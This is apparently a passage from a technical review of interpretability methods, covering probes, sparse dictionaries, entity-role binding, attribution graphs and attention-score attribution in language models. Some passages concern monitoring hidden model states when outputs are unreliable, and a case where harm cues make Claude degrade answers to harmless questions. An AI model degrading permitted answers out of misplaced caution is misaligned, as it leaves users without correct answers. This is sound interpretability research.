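The near-perfect accuracies come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. A probe that had learned a general direction for "agent" should also work on a new pair. When tested on new pairs, the probes applied at the end of the sentence did worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 0.283 from the full vector and 0.320 from the J-space component. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this failure to the probing setup, because it occurred with every part of the vector.

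At the noun's own token, the full vector transferred to new pairs with an accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644, while the J-space component stayed close to chance at 0.510 to 0.524. This supports their conclusion that the lens misses roles, but it is only modest evidence for a role direction shared by all nouns.

The order of the prompt may also matter. The question about roles came after the sentence, so the vectors in the sentence could not reflect it. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters the J-space depends on the task. When they asked Claude in advance to name the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read the passage, but it did not appear when they asked only for the next word, even though the model correctly predicted an adjective. Roles might similarly appear in the lens if the question came before the sentence, which Dawlah and colleagues did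 not test.

### Whether a sparse dictionary would do better

A result about the lens may not hold for sparse autoencoders. The lens has a direction for "doctor" but none for "doctor as agent", because no token has that meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations, so they don't have to match the meanings of tokens. It also covers much more of the vector, including much of the part where the probes found the role.

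Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a way for one vector to hold roles, called a tensor product representation. It multiplies each word's vector f by a vector r for the word's role and adds up the results:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

In the simplest case, two entities and two roles need four numbers, one each for "model as deceiver", "model as deceived", "user as deceiver" and "user as deceived". "The model deceives the user" is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the reverse is (0, 1, 1, 0). A dictionary trained on such vectors could learn a separate feature for each of the four combinations.

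This structure might also explain why the probes failed to transfer at the end of the sentence. A probe can separate the two vectors above with the weights (1, −1, −1, 1), but these weights are no help with a doctor and a nurse, whose roles would be in other numbers. At a noun's own token, the probe only needs that noun's role, so a more general direction could work. (This would explain accuracy near chance, but not accuracy well below it.)

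To test whether autoencoders learn such features, Zhang and McCoy trained them on the vectors at the period of sentences like "the actor will see the chef." They checked for features that match a word in a particular role, such as "actor" as the subject. Their score is the probability that a feature is more active when its word and role are present than when they are not, so chance is 50%. Ordinary autoencoders, which had no information about the roles, scored 94% to 98% on three language models.

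So a dictionary can contain features for roles. However, the subject always came first in these sentences, so a feature that seems to represent "actor as subject" could instead represent "actor named first". The autoencoders were also given only this one type of sentence. A dictionary for ordinary text would need a feature for every word in every role, a number that Zhang and McCoy call "hopelessly large". In the toy model described earlier, an autoencoder did not find clean features for combinations of person and relation. Even where a role feature exists, its automatic label may leave out the role.

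### Matching the tags of entities and attributes

Other methods read the binding itself instead of a list of concepts. They build on the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt, the matching tags that a model adds to the tokens for "Alice" and "France". For the k-th pair in a text, the vector at either token is roughly

f(word) + b(k)

where f depends on the word and b, the tag, depends on the pair. (The tags for entities and attributes can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.)

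Tags from one task often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people and their countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, 0.71 with tags from one about colored shapes, 0.47 with tags from short biographies, and 0.31 with random vectors. The model made mistakes when tags were too similar. These results suggest that tags share a region of the activation space, where comparing them could show which tokens belong together.

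Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, turned this into a method for reading whole facts:

1. Separate probes, built from averaged directions, find the names, countries, occupations and foods represented at the tokens of a text.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method compares its tag with those of all the names and picks the closest match.

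The second step requires knowing where in the vector the tags are. To find out, the researchers took a text with two pairs and moved the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. They then considered small changes x to a name's vector and y to an attribute's vector, and measured the probability F(x, y) of a correct answer. The matrix of second derivatives

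H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

shows which combinations of x and y restore the pairing. The 50 most important of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap who was paired with what.

The researchers tested the probes on Tulu-2-13b, using texts that state a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people. The overlap between the decoded facts and the true ones was 0.99 for simple templates, 0.90 for short stories and 0.78 for Spanish translations of the stories. Overlap gives credit for partly correct results, and the probes got all six facts right in only 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations.

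The probes were most useful when the model's answers were unreliable. Adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the templates lowered the overlap for the model's own answers from 1.00 to 0.49, while the overlap for the probes stayed at 0.99. So the model still represented the facts correctly, even though its answers didn't reflect them.

The tag comparison is harder in texts with more people. With three, it did not clearly separate the second from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports a related problem across nine models and ten tasks. Models can retrieve an entity by its place in the order of pairs, but this becomes unreliable in the middle of a long context, where they depend more on two other mechanisms. A method that reads only one kind of tag may therefore work best on short texts.

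Matching tags doesn't identify roles either. Feng and colleagues infer the relation from the type of word, so they take a country paired with a name to be where that person lives. In "The model plans to deceive the user", either entity could be the deceiver going by type alone, and matching the two wouldn't show which one is. Feng and colleagues leave roles to future work.

### A grid of entities and relations

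Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (April 2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, come closer to roles by adding the relation. One of their texts might give a birthplace and a current home for Sean, then for Jose. All four are cities, so the type of word doesn't reveal the relation. Dai and colleagues therefore label each city with two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in the order the text introduces them. Jose is the second person and current home is the second relation, so if Jose now lives in Berlin, "Berlin" is labeled (2, 2).

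They looked for these numbers in the activations at the attribute's token, in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions that best predict both numbers. With two to five directions, the predictions accounted for about 95% of the variance in the numbers across 13 ways of arranging the facts. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

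Several interventions suggest that the models use this grid. Dai and colleagues gave the model Sean and his current city as an example and asked for Jose's equivalent. As they moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the correct cell and declined with distance from it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. When they shifted the relation number at the example city by one, the model's scores moved toward the answer for the next relation.

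They also tried the method on texts designed to test for gender stereotyping, such as one in which the CEO is female and the nurse is male. It identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.94 when the text contradicted the stereotype and 0.95 when the text matched it. Both figures are higher than the averages reported for propositional probes.

However, directions learned from one subject area, such as countries, often worked poorly in another. Adding a correction vector improved the fit, but some of that improvement is built in, because the formula computes a separate correction for each cell from examples whose cell is already known. The texts were synthetic, and the method worked on a collection of real documents only where the text resembled its training examples.

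Chalmers suggests using sparse autoencoders to supply the concepts and binding probes to determine how they fit together. For the sentence about deception, the grid's cell for the first entity and first relation might contain "user", and for the reversed sentence it might contain "model", which would be enough to tell the two sentences apart. But Dai and colleagues did not study how a model numbers a noun that can be either the entity or the attribute, which is what changes between "the model plans to deceive the user" and its reverse.

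## Tracing a feature back to the tokens that supplied it

Suppose a "tall" feature is active at the last period of "Alice is tall. Bob is calm." Here it clearly describes Alice, but in a longer text we might not know whom it describes, and the activation alone wouldn't show it. Because the vector at each position is a running sum, we can split the activation into contributions from earlier positions.

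### Dividing an activation among source positions

When attention head h copies information from a source position s to position t, it adds

A_h(t, s) · eᵢᵀ W_O W_V x_s

to the input of feature i at position t. As before, A_h(t, s) is the attention weight, x_s is the vector at the source position, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that determine what the head copies. The new symbol, eᵢ, is the feature's encoder direction. Multiplying by eᵢᵀ gives the amount by which the copied content activates the feature.

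Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derive the formula for transcoder features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The same algebra works when a linear probe's direction or an averaged direction replaces eᵢ.

The split requires two simplifications. Attention weights depend on the vectors, but we hold them fixed at the values the model computed for this text. The model also rescales each vector before passing it to a layer (normalization), and we treat the scaling factor as a constant. The feature's total input is then the sum of the contributions, the input from whatever else is in the vector at t, and a constant from the encoder. The feature is active if this total is high enough.

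Here is the split for the "tall" feature at the last period, with a single head and invented numbers:

| Source position | Attention weight | eᵢᵀ W_O W_V x_s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| tall | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| . | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Bob | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| calm | 0.15 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| . | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

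The feature is active on Bob's period, but Alice's sentence supplies 1.92 of the head's total contribution of 2.00, or 96%. The attention weights alone would have shown the source less accurately, because "calm" gets 15% of the attention but slightly lowers the activation.

The product eᵢᵀ W_O W_V is a direction that doesn't depend on the text. It shows which content the head would turn into this feature. If the feature is an echo of the kind Wattenberg and Viégas describe, this direction should resemble the one for "tall" in its ordinary sense. Dunefsky and colleagues also compare encoder directions with token embeddings, as Liu and Deng do. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mostly Polish surnames.

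*Circuit Insights* (2025) uses attributions like these to help label features automatically. Including the source tokens in the labeller's input might reveal that a "tall" feature regularly gets its input from the previous person's description, which the usual procedure would miss.

### A source position is not a source entity

The largest contribution in the example comes from the period after "tall". A period by itself carries no information about height, so it must have received that information from earlier tokens. It is a relay position, and we have to apply the formula again there to find where the height information came from.

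Relay tokens can mislead a trace when they belong to a different character from the one the feature describes. Suppose the height information at the last period came mostly from "Bob", and "Bob" had received it from "tall" in the previous sentence, which described someone else. A trace that stopped after one step would end at Bob's own token and seem to confirm the bound reading. This could easily happen, since Bogdan and Lindsey's probes could decode one character's trait from the next character's tokens.

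Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed an early tool for such traces. They trained autoencoders on the combined output of all heads in an attention layer. Everything in that output comes through attention, so a feature's whole activation, apart from a constant, can be divided among the source positions. They trained an autoencoder for every layer of GPT-2 Small and judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable.

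In one simple trace, from the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a feature at "She" gets its input from "anda", the last token of "Amanda", where features for that name are active. The source is several tokens away, but "She" refers to Amanda, so the bound reading is still right.

In "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", the most active layer-10 feature at the end gets 0.52 of its input from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Kissane and colleagues split the 0.52 among the features at "is" and traced one of them back through earlier layers to a feature that is active on the word after "Dave". So at least some of the input from "is" was information about Dave.

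The trace can't show how much of this came from other tokens. The dictionary's error was the largest single part of the 0.52, at 0.13, and the traced feature accounted for only 0.06. The largest contribution to that feature came from an MLP layer, where the tool had to stop because an MLP isn't linear.

### Attribution graphs

MLPs cause a second, less obvious problem. If a head brings Alice's height to Bob's period and an MLP there transforms it, a later feature gets its input from the MLP. The one-step formula would count that input as content from Bob's own position.

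Transcoders solve this by replacing the MLP's neurons with sparse features. Once they are in place, feature j contributes

fⱼ · (dⱼ · eᵢ)

to a later feature i at the same position, where fⱼ is its strength and dⱼ the direction it writes. Only fⱼ depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues alternate between this formula and the one for attention, keeping only the largest contributions at each step, until the trace reaches the input tokens.

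In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into the attribution graphs used to find planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given text, they replace the MLPs with these features, add back the reconstruction error, and hold attention and normalization fixed. The resulting model exactly matches the original's activations and output, but only on that text.

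The graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, input tokens, errors and possible next tokens. An edge from node j to node i has the weight

(strength of j) × (effect of one unit of j on the input of i)

and a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. One of their examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing the matching initials. When the researchers suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial weakened too.

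An edge between two positions covers every route through attention, including routes that pass through other tokens. The effect along a route contains one factor A_h W_O W_V per attention step. So if Alice's period only passes on what it received, "tall" can have a direct edge to a feature at Bob's last period, and the relay doesn't appear in the graph. The relay gets a node only if a transcoder feature is active there and contributes to the effect. This makes the original word easier to find, but a direct edge doesn't imply that one position attended directly to the other.

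#### What pruning keeps

Even a short text can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. They ignore the edges' signs and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If M is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

M + M² + M³ + …

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the next token and removes the least influential. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. In one example, the strictest setting left 27 nodes and the loosest left 236. Hanna and Ameisen limit their graphs from the start to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

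Pruning a graph by influence on the output is sensible for explaining that output, but it can remove the feature we want to trace. A "tall" feature at Bob's period may be in the vector and still have almost no influence on the next word. To find its source, we should start from that feature and follow its incoming edges before any pruning.

A trace also can't tell a description from a prediction. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" next. The source is right, but the features at the end are output features. (The graph also omits why attention went to "Sally" in the first place, namely that "Aunt" came before it, which takes a separate analysis of the attention scores.)

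#### How faithful the graphs are

The researchers checked the graphs by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. Some of this agreement is expected because the researchers kept attention fixed in these experiments too, which nearly guarantees that the direct edges match. The effects further along a path are the informative test of the graphs.

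A more general test applied the same disturbances to the original model and its replacement, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match got considerably worse over the following layers. Graphs therefore seem more reliable for tracing a feature's nearby causes than for tracing a path through most of the network.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to GPT-2 Small and the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should continue with a number above 11. As expected, the graph runs mainly from the token "11" to the final position. But when Goodfire varied the first year, two of the most influential features promoted much the same numbers regardless. They even favored 62 after 1790, which is too low. A graph can therefore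 identify the main source token without showing how each feature uses the information from it.

### Where the trace breaks

An error node is the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. It has a position and a layer and can pass information to later nodes, but it has no incoming edges. If a "tall" feature gets its input from an error node at Bob's token, we know where the unexplained content entered the trace but not whether it originally came from Alice.

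Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the problem. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from something other than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter and gives the share of the total influence on the output that goes all the way back to input tokens. These are the scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", with dictionaries of the same size:

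| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error node and never leads to a word.

Completeness scores can be similar even when replacement scores are very different, because losses compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, 64% would remain traceable after two steps, 41% after four and 21% after seven. Cross-layer transcoders help mainly by shortening the paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

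With the separate transcoders, one path in that graph consisted of seven steps between features for Copenhagen, each passing the same information to the next. If the dictionary had lacked any one of these features, the trace would have stopped there. The cross-layer version combines them into features in the first layer, so the trace can break in fewer places. But its graph no longer follows the steps the model actually takes.

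Tracing can fail entirely on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to any of those words.

A trace can also find the source token without identifying the entity. In "Alice says Bob is tall", the position of the source word "tall" doesn't show which of the two people it describes. The reader would have to work that out from the text or from how the model binds attributes to entities.

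### Replacing attention with interpretable parts

The graphs replace MLPs but leave attention heads as they are, and a single head often does several unrelated things. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a sparse substitute for whole attention layers, called Lorsa. For Llama-3.1-8B it has about 32,000 small units per layer instead of 32 heads, of which 128 are active at any token. Each unit writes in only one direction, so its strength at position t is a single number:

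z(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) · v(s)

Here v(s) is how much of the unit's chosen content is present at position s. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one source position, so the terms show exactly how much each position contributed to the unit, but the unit only approximates the original attention layer.

In the sum "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A reader who saw just one of these units would know which position the information came from, but would have only part of that information.

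He and colleagues also tested how well a language model could explain the units of the small model Pythia-160M. Across 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about equally well in the rest. About a quarter of the units correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads. This matters less for tracing sources, because we can add up the contributions of all heads from the same position.

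Lorsa was combined with transcoders in February 2026, according to the release notes of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package for sparse dictionaries. The combined system is called the Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers circuit graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on a public website. Attention units have their own nodes in these graphs, and readers can see the source positions for each unit.

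### Tracing without a trained dictionary

Two recent methods work directly on the original model, which avoids the errors of a transcoder. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the vector at every position into one part per input token. At the start, each position holds only the part for its own token. Attention then moves the parts around with its weights held fixed, and at any layer the parts still add up to the full vector. For a direction v, the activation at position t is therefore

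v · x_t = Σₘ v · x_t,m

where x_t,m is the part that belongs to input token m. Relays are no longer a problem, because the part for "tall" is still the part for "tall" after it has passed through a period.

The difficulty is again the MLP. Hong and colleagues keep each neuron's output as it was and divide it among the tokens according to

share of token m = exp(aₘ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

where aₘ is what the part for token m adds to the neuron's input. But exp(0) is 1, so a token that adds nothing still gets a share. If "tall" adds 2 and the other seven tokens of our text add nothing, "tall" gets about 51% of the credit and the other seven get 49% between them. The parts always add up exactly, but that doesn't make the division right.

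DePass does well in a practical test that used a linear probe for untruthfulness, not dictionary features. The researchers put false statements in front of questions, then masked the tokens that seemed responsible for misleading the model. An earlier method, TACS, picks tokens whose own vectors point in the untruthful direction, which is close to a bound reading. DePass picks the tokens that supplied that direction. With Llama-2-7b-chat on a set of factual questions, accuracy was 57.5% without the false statements and 10.2% with them. Masking raised it to 25.7% with TACS and 43.1% with DePass. DePass did better than TACS in ten of twelve comparisons across six models, and both exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

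*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that works backward from an output or from any component inside the model. At each attention head, UNPACK follows three branches with equal weight, one for the content the head copied and one for each side of the comparison that determined where it read. A word that only helped attention find "tall" therefore also gets credit. The branch for copied content is the relevant one for determining whose height a feature represents.

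They compared their scores for heads and MLP layers with the damage caused by cutting those components off from later ones. Within layers, the rank correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence about large components, but it doesn't directly test the source of a single feature.

Chen and colleagues also found that a component can contribute a lot without being important for the task. They traced sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice", and compared them with control texts that didn't involve this task. Earlier experiments had established which heads in GPT-2 Small matter for the task. In layers 2 to 6, these heads appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often for the control texts, while the drop for other heads was at most 19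 points. Components in the first layer were credited with large contributions for both kinds of text, so those contributions had little to do with who received the drink.

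## Explaining why attention read those tokens

A trace with fixed attention can show that a "tall" feature at Bob's period got its input from Alice's sentence. It doesn't show why the head read that sentence rather than another, because it takes the attention weights as given. The trace would look the same whether the head favors the previous character, tall people or periods in general.

For some texts, an attribution graph leaves out the main part of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model writes "Sally" because attention read the earlier "Sally", but not why attention read that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain the attention as well, using dictionary features of the same model.

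### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before a head assigns its weights, it computes a score for each position it could read. Let x_q be the vector at the position that reads (the query position) and x_k the vector at a position it could read (the key position). Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

S(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. A dictionary describes both vectors as sums:

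x_q = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b + e_q

x_k = Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ + b + e_k

The f's and g's are the feature strengths at the two positions, and b and e are the bias and error as before. Multiplying out gives four groups of terms:

- feature with feature: Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)
- query feature with key bias or error: Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵀ W_QK (b + e_k)
- query bias or error with key feature: Σⱼ gⱼ (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK dⱼ
- biases and errors only: (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK (b + e_k)

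This breakdown is the QK attribution of the score, and its terms add up to the score exactly. A term in the first group is large only if feature i is active at the query position, feature j is active at the key position, and the head's weights link the two. Terms with the query bias favor certain keys regardless of the word at the query position.

Here is an invented example for the second "Aunt" as it reads "Sally":

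| At the second "Aunt" | At "Sally" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "aunt" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 3.0 |
| Bias | "first name" | 1.0 |
| "aunt" | Error | 0.5 |

The score for "Sally" is 4.5. If "visiting" has a score of 1.0, "Sally" gets about 33 times as much attention (e^3.5). Without the first row, "Sally" would get only about 1.6 times as much.

Errors matter more here than in tracing copied content because they enter at both the query and key positions. If features accounted for 80% of the relevant content at each position, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score.

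The number of pairs is also a problem, since 300 active features at each position make 90,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. The earlier *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trained a mask that removes pairs the attention pattern doesn't need.

### Which heads carried an edge

A large model has hundreds of heads or more, so we also need to know which of them matter for a given edge in the graph. Suppose a source feature at position s has strength a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature one layer later, at position t, has strength a_t and direction v_t. The head loading is the amount of the edge that head h carries:

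loading of h = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_h(t, s)

As before, W_O and W_V determine what head h copies, and A_h(t, s) is its attention weight. The loadings of all heads add up to the part of the edge that passes through attention. An analyst can pick the heads with the highest loadings and look up their QK attributions for the same two positions.

The formula works only for neighboring layers. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 32 heads per layer, information can go through any one of the heads or skip attention at each layer. That makes 33¹⁰ possible routes, more than a quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only from one layer to the next.

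Besides requiring extra training, residual-stream dictionaries do not make the steps through MLPs linear, as transcoders did, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the text being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues also tried two kinds of dictionary for the attention layers, but the errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### "Aunt Sally"

For the completion "Sally", the method finds two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads reads from "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a feature at "Aunt" for titles that come before names, such as "Mr." The heads write to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt".

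In later layers, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" fits both categories, so these heads attend to it and copy it.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only those heads' keys. The content available for copying stayed the same, but the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead.

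The bound reading is correct here because Sally is an aunt, but in this text the feature mainly helps attention find the token. A trace of copied content would not show that.

An attention score can also have several independent causes. When the text has "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", one match links the feature "Mary" to the feature "token after 'Mary'", and another links features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. A list of the top features at each position would not show which ones match.

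### Options marked as correct

In the multiple-choice case, the model reads the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B". The graph with fixed attention had an edge from the letter "B" to the answer, but did not show why the model chose that letter.

QK attribution explains why attention read those tokens. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features are active on the tokens of option B, and the heads that carry the answer generally attend more to tokens with these features. They do so even more strongly when a feature at the final position indicates that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly.

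A "correct answer" feature at "1945" describes the year only in relation to the question. If the question were about the end of the American Civil War, the feature should be active on "1865" instead. It seems to combine features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but error nodes hide its inputs from other tokens, so its origin is less clear.

#### When the feature is there and the heads read elsewhere

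An active "correct answer" feature doesn't guarantee that attention goes to that option. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

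The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases. But a "refuse and redirect" feature at the query position and "harm detection" features at the key positions now lowered the score, with an interaction 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. As a result, the heads often read the wrong option.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%, even when done only on the query side of some middle-layer heads. Suppressing "harm detection" on the right option did not reliably help, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The error terms also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers couldn't yet explain.

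So a reader could have an accurate list of the features at the right option and still predict the wrong answer. The negative pair is visible only if we also look at the query position.

#### Does every model use such a feature?

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that these features can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. When the options come before the question, the model can't determine which one is correct while processing them. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order.

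The post also identified the heads that contribute most directly to the answer in three Llama models, and these heads were nearly the same for both orders. This makes it doubtful that "correct answer" features are the main mechanism in those models. However, the same heads could read different features in the two cases, which a list of heads would not show.

Some evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku supports that possibility. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining one attention head across a wide range of ordinary text, and applies it to an answer-selection head. None of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have a more general role, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. In other texts, it matched features for sentiment labels or for speakers in a dialogue.

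The features in these pairs are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single behavior, though they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the behavior precisely enough to test it.

### Yellow bananas and red bananas

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether "The color of a banana is yellow" is true, and "No" when the stated color is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's color and then compares it with the stated one, although they had expected it to.

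Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from the token "banana". But the features active at that token are mostly for bananas and nouns in general, and they differ little between the two texts, so they don't explain why the same word supports "plausible" in one text and "discordant" in the other.

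Concordance heads carry information from "banana" to the color word when the two match, and discordance heads carry it when they clash. In concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. These effects are reversed in discordance heads.

With invented numbers, suppose that each head chooses between "banana" and one other position with a score of zero. The color and "banana" contribute +2 or −2 to the score:

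| Stated color | Concordance head's attention to "banana" | Discordance head's attention to "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Red | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Both heads read the same vector at "banana". The concordance head turns it into "plausible property", and the discordance head turns it into "discordant statement". The answer can therefore change while the features at "banana" stay the same.

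Kamath and colleagues tested this on the text with the yellow banana. On the query side of these heads, they suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head also flipped the answer.

Steering the concordance heads to turn "No" into "Yes" required more strength than steering the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". This might be because a statement must pass several checks to be true, but failing one makes it false.

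The same heads help check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature active at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of five interacts with the feature for "5". This raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads. If the text has "6" instead of "5", the signs reverse.

A relation between two tokens may not appear in either token's feature list. At the layer where the attention heads compare "yellow" and "banana", "yellow" has features for the color and "banana" has features for the fruit, but none of these needs to represent that the two match. Later layers have a feature for the result of this comparison, but its label, "plausible properties of things", doesn't mention the banana or its color.

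Not every comparison works this way. Qwen3-32B, for example, apparently compared neighboring characters' traits in its MLPs, with both traits already in one vector.

### A feature for Zambia on the word "a"

Luger and colleagues found another relation that depends on a head's weights. One middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to read places that don't belong with the place at the query position. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country, though one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

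In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After multiplication by the head's query and key matrices, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. So the head's weights turn the match between a country and its own cities into a lower attention score.

The head's behavior on ordinary text was harder to understand. In one text, 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". According to QK attribution, the strongest feature pair was an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory" and a "Zambian" feature at "a".

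The text is about a trip to Zambia, and it had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. At the token "a", an earlier head had attended to that name and written the Zambian features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median attention to "a" was 0.27.

This is direct evidence, from dictionary features in a production model, that a token can carry a feature for something it doesn't name. The model uses that feature at least to direct attention, so the word "a" alone doesn't explain why the head read it.

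The head's other behavior is less clear, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what it does. A different head does three unrelated jobs. It links the two tokens of a year like 1776, the parts of a long word, and consecutive line breaks. QK attributions on individual examples suggested that it links the tokens of years from 1000 to 1999, but the researchers found strong attention only up to 1986. So an attribution can correctly explain a head's attention in one text without showing how the head behaves in others.

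### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains scores, but a head's attention depends on how the scores compare:

A(q, k) = exp S(q, k) / Σₖ′ exp S(q, k′)

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights. Any term with the key-side bias b is the same at every position (leaving normalization aside), so it cancels out however large it is. A modest term that varies between positions can decide where the head reads if the competing scores are close.

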